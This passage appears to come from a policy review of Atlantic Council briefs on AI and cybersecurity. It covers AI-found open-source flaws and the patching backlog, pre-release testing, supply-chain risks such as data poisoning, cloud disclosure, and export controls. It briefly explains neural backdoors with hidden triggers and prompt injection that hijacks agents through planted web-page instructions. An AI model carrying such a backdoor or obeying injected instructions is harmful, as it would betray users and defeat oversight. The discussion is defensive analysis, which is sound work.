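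Roberts is mainly concerned with companies that sell spyware, which depend on zero-days. In 2025 they topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states such as China. If AI makes zero-days cheaper, existing sellers can do more business, new ones can enter the market, and sanctions are less likely to make a seller unprofitable. The economic argument is sound, but Roberts's example of wider access, iPhone exploit kits that have reached criminal groups, doesn't show that AI was responsible. Roberts recommends funding tests of defensive AI, keeping up sanctions on spyware companies and moving to memory-safe programming languages. Moving to memory-safe languages looks especially useful now, because they rule out whole classes of flaws however good attackers are at finding them.

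### From finding flaws to fixing them

In a June 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, Brackett argued that AI companies were finding flaws in open-source code faster than anyone could deal with them. The May figures below are the ones Brackett used. The November figures are from the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings, and they also include flaws found by its other models:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
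|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. The top row counts suspected flaws that no one has checked yet. A person has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. A maintainer then has to understand the report, write a patch that breaks nothing else and release it, and users have to install it. With AI, the search takes little effort, but people still do most of the rest. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. They confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others are duplicates, and some are confirmed flaws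 that Anthropic hasn't had the capacity to report.

Paid staff fix flaws in their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a public Anthropic model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes open source's slower pace largely to its reliance on volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

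AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws and found a low success rate. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. The six flaws were unusually complex and stronger models have come out since, so today's models may well do better on ordinary flaws.

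The size of the backlog is disputed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a project has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

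In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. The low share of fixes is partly due to timing, since many of those entries may still be within the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before it publishes details. Duplicates also jumped from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw the company had already recorded itself, so the jump reflects badly on Anthropic's record-keeping and is little evidence for Garrity's view that other people are finding the flaws first.

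Garrity's criticism of the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, in many cases because they had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's published accuracy rate of 94.2 per cent covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl's experience shows how much work the unchecked reports can create, although one project isn't enough to establish their overall accuracy.

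### What AI companies owe maintainers

Brackett wants AI companies to support maintainers, publish their data and show restraint. Support means money, infrastructure and direct help, and it should strengthen whole projects as well as fix individual flaws. Brackett suggests using measures such as Scorecard to see which projects are healthy enough to respond.

Brackett complained that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 ledger entries. The companies could publish totals by type of flaw, the cost of finding them and how maintainers responded, without identifying any unfixed flaw. Restraint means not using open-source projects as a testing ground or their flaws to advertise to business customers. Brackett approved of having outside firms check findings before maintainers see them.

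Anthropic has since launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project only if its maintainers sign up. This shows some restraint, but maintainers who sign up have to sort the findings themselves, without the outside check that Brackett praised.

The companies argue that they should search for flaws at scale because attackers will soon be able to do the same. Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview, and wants defenders to find the flaws first. It found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website. A patch is now available.

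Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. VulnCheck warned in June that adversaries might discover and exploit flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue. A patch can also show attackers where to look. Brackett cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. The case for mass searching is strong where paid staff can fix the flaws quickly. For volunteer projects, the case depends on the companies helping with repairs, or at least reporting the worst flaws first.

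On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and a sister project, Alpha-Omega, will use the money to help maintainers sort the flood of reports and fix the flaws they describe. Brackett calls such commitments "a genuine start" and wants other open-source security funds to receive similar support. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said in the same announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem.

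The sum is comparable to the emergency fund that Scott and colleagues proposed in 2023, with companies paying instead of the government. If it were divided among only Anthropic's 5,087 reports, it would come to about $2,500 per report, and maintainers also get reports from many other sources.

### Testing before release

In 2024 Hamin and Scott said that lawmakers should consider requiring security testing before a model's release if AI's abilities kept growing in the riskiest areas, including the discovery of zero-days. Those abilities have since grown. Hamin and Scott gave the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires medical device makers to document how they manage cybersecurity risks. Because the FDA controls access to the market, it can make each manufacturer justify its own tests instead of writing one standard for everybody.

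They also wanted models tested with and without their safeguards, since users had often got round them. They wanted independent researchers to have a legal route to access, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to keep quiet about bad results. They also wanted the government to publish as much as secrecy allows.

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is much weaker. Under it, the government asks companies for access to their most advanced models for a cybersecurity review up to thirty days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

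Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had suggested a licensing system like the FDA's for new medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that technology companies and others in the White House objected. The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?* quotes The Atlantic calling the result "relatively toothless" because most big AI companies had already agreed to government testing.

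The results will be classified, and the agencies involved are short of staff. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at 20 to 30 full-time employees and CISA at 2,200, down from 3,400. The government has other ways to stop a model. Within two weeks of the order, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company temporarily disabled customer access. But companies can't prepare for an intervention like that as they could for a published test.

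Anthropic's conduct can support either side of the argument about compulsory testing. It kept Mythos Preview from the public though no law required it to, and on 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. About three weeks later it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The safeguards may well have improved enough in that time, but because the tests are voluntary and the results classified, outsiders have little besides the company's word to judge by.

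## How to secure the data, cloud services and models behind AI

Even careful testing before release doesn't stop someone from stealing an AI model, and it may not reveal that someone tampered with the training data. The Initiative's recent work covers how to protect the AI supply chain, meaning the chips, cloud services, software, data and models needed to build and run an AI system. Its staff and fellows divide an AI system into parts and ask which security measures suit each one. They haven't collected attacks on AI the way they collected software supply chain attacks for Breaking Trust.

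Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, lists seven components on the data side:

| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples a model learns from | Common Crawl, a free archive of over 250 billion web pages |
| Testing data | Examples for measuring how well a trained model works | Pictures of cats and dogs the model hasn't seen |
| Model | The whole program that turns inputs into outputs | A translation model |
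| Architecture | The layout of how data flows through the model | ResNet, a layered design for recognising images |
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which fix how it behaves | Numbers that link a self-driving car's sensors to its steering |
| Application programming interface (API) | Software that lets other programs send data to a model and get results back | A medical student's script that uploads clinic images in batches |
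| Software development kit (SDK) | Ready-made code for building a service into an app | A phone app that connects to a translation model |

The categories overlap because a model consists of its architecture and weights, and one project's training data can be another's testing data. APIs and SDKs are code, but Sherman includes them because data passes through them. The list has no separate entry for what users type into a model or what it returns, although that may be the most sensitive data for a hospital or law firm.

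### Matching data to protections

Sherman offers three ways to choose protections for a component, one of which is to look at the state of the data. For stored data, NIST recommends encryption, offline storage and special hardware to hold the keys. Data moving between computers also needs encryption, along with measures that disguise the traffic. Data in use is harder to protect because most programs must decrypt it before they can work on it.

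Another way is to start from the attacker. Sherman imagines a university that fears industrial spies who are good at breaking into routers but can't break strong encryption. It should encrypt its health data, keep it offline where possible and store the keys separately. A start-up facing a military hacker who can also decrypt data needs more, such as divided systems and fake copies of its model weights. This works only if an organisation knows who is after its data. Breaking Trust often relies on guesses about who the attacker was, even for attacks that had already happened.

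Organisations can also check who owns a supplier and where it is registered, write security requirements into contracts and commission audits. Sherman admits that many companies are secretive and that free datasets often have obscure origins. If a dataset draws on 250 billion web pages, nobody can vet the owners of them all.

### What encryption can't detect

Suppose a company scrapes pictures from the web to train a model that recognises road signs, and an attacker has already posted pictures of stop signs labelled as speed limits. The company encrypts the pictures, restricts who can open them and computes a hash to detect later changes. These measures work as intended, but the model still learns the false labels because they were there before the company collected the pictures. SolarWinds had the same problem when it signed an update that intruders had already altered.

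Sherman finds that standard security practice does not adequately protect against this kind of data poisoning. The company has to examine the pictures themselves. NIST guidance suggests removing poisoned examples before training, or using differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the result. Differential privacy helps less when an attacker has planted many examples.

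Standard practice is also weak against neural backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that attackers can plant in a model through its training data or architecture. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd mark on a road sign. Ordinary test data won't contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests. Many defences assume the attacker works in a specific way, and researchers have studied images more than video.

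Sherman recommends filtering training data, testing models for backdoors and making suppliers state what they have done about both. Supplier statements are the weakest of these measures, because a supplier that has been deceived can still honestly say it filtered its data. NIST published guidance on poisoning six months before Sherman's brief, so defences that work against unanticipated attackers are scarcer than guidance.

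### Should model weights come first?

Sherman criticizes Washington for fixating on one AI component at a time. In the late 2010s, officials and technology companies treated the quantity of training data as the key to leadership in AI, and some argued that privacy laws would help China win. By 2025, much of the attention had moved to model weights. The privacy and security rules that people had dismissed as a burden are the kind that would help protect weights from theft.

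The evidence for this swing comes from selected interviews, policy papers and news coverage. Sherman also notes that policymakers were spending a lot of time on computing power, so "one at a time" is a little too simple.

There is a good case for protecting model weights first, and a May 2024 RAND report focused on preventing their theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the expensive training run that produced them and can remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back. Much training data, by contrast, is already public.

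Sherman doesn't really reject this, since the brief allows stronger controls on large sets of weights than on small, less sensitive datasets. The disagreement matters only if protecting weights displaces all other security work. Restricting access to a model's weights does nothing about a backdoor already in them, and it is irrelevant to models whose makers publish the weights.

A bigger weakness is that Sherman leaves out AI agents, on the grounds that their permissions and partial autonomy would complicate the framework. That was a reasonable simplification in 2025, but the omission matters more now that models carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent reads web pages and emails, and may hold passwords that let it act in other systems. An attacker can misuse that access by hiding an instruction in a page the agent will read, without touching the training data, architecture or weights.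 None of the seven components covers the agent's permissions or the text it reads, so a company that used the list unchanged would miss both, though it could extend Sherman's methods to cover them.

### Health data

Sherman (2026) has since applied the framework to health care in *The US AI health data collision*. Sherman expects three pressures to keep shaping US policy on sending health data abroad: disputes with the EU over whether American privacy protection is adequate, security worries about transfers to China, and talk of an AI arms race. Sherman notes that changes in that policy could affect all seven components. The brief is part of the Atlantic Council's *The Data Rules Project*, which studies how restrictions on data affect drug discovery in the United States, the EU, China, India and Japan.

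A full report followed on 22 September 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *In-Depth Research & Reports*, it examines how health and drug companies interact with the data components, and how differing national rules affect their ability to innovate responsibly. The 2025 brief treated the problem of differing rules only in passing. For example, a drug company that wants to train a model on patient records from several countries may not be allowed to move the records, even if it protects them perfectly.

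### Does it matter where the servers are?

Many governments also restrict where cloud providers may keep data. AI companies rely heavily on computing power rented from these providers to train and run models. Brackett (2025) argues in *Cloudbusting* that a cloud service's location is a poor guide to its security. A badly configured system is just as exposed in Paris as in Virginia. Separate clouds can also share flaws. The security company Wiz found similar weaknesses in Microsoft's and Google's versions of an open-source database, although the two companies had developed those versions independently.

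Location rules can make services less resilient. Ukraine suspended its own rules as it prepared for Russia's invasion, to move essential government data abroad, where it would be safe from attacks on the country's data centres. Companies also find ways around such rules. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its cloud systems, so Microsoft had people with security clearances supervise engineers in China. The supervisors, called "digital escorts", lacked the technical expertise to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft has reportedly ended the practice for the department.

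Brackett wants governments to judge providers by technical assurances instead. One is to keep checking users' identities after they log in. Another is confidential computing, which processes data in isolated hardware and lets customers verify remotely that nobody has altered the code or data. Brackett says this hardware isn't yet widely available or cost-effective.

Some of the evidence about costs comes from interested parties. Brackett writes that filings by the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry bodies "prove" that location rules are expensive, but those bodies represent the companies that would pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all fund the Atlantic Council, would welcome fewer location rules but would probably be less pleased with Brackett's proposal to make cloud providers share security data with governments.

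Supporters of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on, worry about legal authority over data and providers as well as break-ins. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can obtain data that an American provider controls, even when the server is abroad. A government can also enforce its laws more easily against a company with staff and equipment in the country.

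Events in June 2026 strengthened their case. The export controls that made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department lifted them less than three weeks later, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *AI Outwits Its Guardrails* said the episode confirmed European worries about depending on American AI. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that other states need stronger capabilities of their own.

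Technical assurances address only some of the concerns about sovereignty. If customers hold their own encryption keys, a provider can't hand over readable data, but a foreign government can still order the provider to switch off the service. Putting the servers in Europe doesn't prevent this if an American company runs them. Sovereignty is a strong reason to keep a local alternative for essential services, but a much weaker reason to regulate where servers are located.

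### Cloud flaws that nobody records

Customers need to know about a cloud service's flaws to judge its security, but Brackett (2026), in *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, finds that providers often don't disclose them. A flaw found in software that customers run themselves normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which helps customers identify the flaw and find the patch. The US government's public National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity. But a cloud provider can repair its own servers without customers doing anything, so it has little practical reason to announce the flaw. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws, but they decide which flaws are critical.

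A flaw without a CVE number can't go on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Customers may never learn that their data was at risk. When researchers find a flaw in one cloud, nobody has a systematic way to check whether other clouds share it. Wiz backs a public database of known cloud flaws but can't compel providers to contribute.

The NVD was already struggling to keep up with the flaws reported to it. It held 339,010 flaws in March 2026, and NIST had acknowledged a year earlier that the backlog was still growing after submissions rose by 32 per cent in 2024. Fuller disclosure by cloud providers would add to the workload, as would the flaws that AI is now finding, so disclosure won't help much unless the NVD gets more money.

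### What the briefs ask of the US government

*Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) repeats most of the March recommendations and adds others on chips, data and open models. This June brief is also a chapter of *Atlantic Council Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Brookie, Felt and colleagues, 2026), so its findings represent the commission's collective view as well as Brackett's work.

| Proposal | Purpose | Position in mid-2026 |
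|---|---|---|
| Fund the NVD adequately | Clear the backlog and keep up with new flaws | Backlog and funding problems continuing in June |
| Revive the Cyber Safety Review Board, with subpoena power and more staff | Investigate major incidents and compel companies to provide evidence | Dissolved in early 2025, with no successor by June |
| Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permanently | Protect companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share information on threats | Lapsed on 30 September 2025; temporary extension only through September 2026 |
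| Create a threat-sharing centre for AI | Pool information about attacks on AI systems | In the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan; still a proposal in June |
| Evaluate Chinese open models | Find their risks before they spread further | Also in the Action Plan; Brackett was still calling for it in June |

The proposals would only partly address the problem of unrecorded cloud flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the 2023 compromise of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and recommended that cloud providers disclose flaws even when customers needn't act, but providers still don't do so comprehensively. Subpoena power would help a new board gather evidence, but it wouldn't make companies follow the board's advice. The 2015 law protects companies that choose to share information, and an AI centre would give them somewhere to share it, but a provider could still choose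 not to.

Brackett comes closest to proposing a duty to report in a passage on international coordination, which suggests adding requirements for cloud flaws and incidents to a planned US incident-reporting rule. That rule had already been delayed to May 2026. The March brief shows how little voluntary disclosure has achieved, so these requirements should have been the leading recommendation.

### Open models

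An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In 2025, downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Brackett also cites an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that, of the start-ups it sees using open models, about 80 per cent use Chinese ones. This is not an estimate for all start-ups. Established companies, including Airbnb and Pinterest, also use Chinese open models.

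Brackett wants the United States to compete by giving universities and non-profits enough computing power to build open models, and by making it legally easier to publish weights and training data. Risk assessments should continue after a model is released, because anyone can retrain it and change how it behaves.

Brackett also wants federal purchasing guidance to consider where a model comes from when an agency will use it for sensitive work. This is somewhat at odds with *Cloudbusting*, which treats a provider's nationality as a poor substitute for technical checks. One reason to treat models differently, which Brackett doesn't give, is that they are harder to check. A buyer with enough access can check how a cloud service is configured, but no test can reliably rule out a backdoor in a model. Even a buyer who has the weights can't find hidden behaviour just by reading them. A model's origin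 is only a rough indication of whether it can be trusted, but it may be one of the few available.

### Limits by country

The US government also wants to keep its adversaries from using the most capable American models. In the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), Jen Roberts argues that limits based on countries and named companies are too easy to get around. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three companies as having likely ties to China's military, but AI export controls didn't cover their subsidiaries.

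Chinese companies can also learn from American models through distillation, or training a rival model on their answers. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, which would make each account harder to distinguish from a busy customer's.

Roberts compares this with the spyware market, where sellers set up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used one to reach European customers. The comparison supports the point about subsidiaries, but spyware sellers were themselves trying to evade the controls, while the most capable American models come from a few companies that can cut customers off. OpenAI, for example, suspended Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation.

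Some limits are worth keeping because going through subsidiaries or false accounts slows a buyer down and gives the seller a chance to notice. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading. Even so, a delay is useful if it gives software maintainers time to fix flaws before more attackers have models that can find them. But the limits also burden allies and ordinary customers, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

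Roberts also wants to keep export controls. The article proposes making AI sellers and resellers find out who ultimately owns their customers, tracking people who move from restricted companies to new ones, screening investment in offensive AI abroad, and getting allies to act together. The ownership checks would address the Singapore loophole most directly, without cutting off a whole country. They would do much less to stop thousands of accounts opened under false names, which sellers have to detect from account activity.
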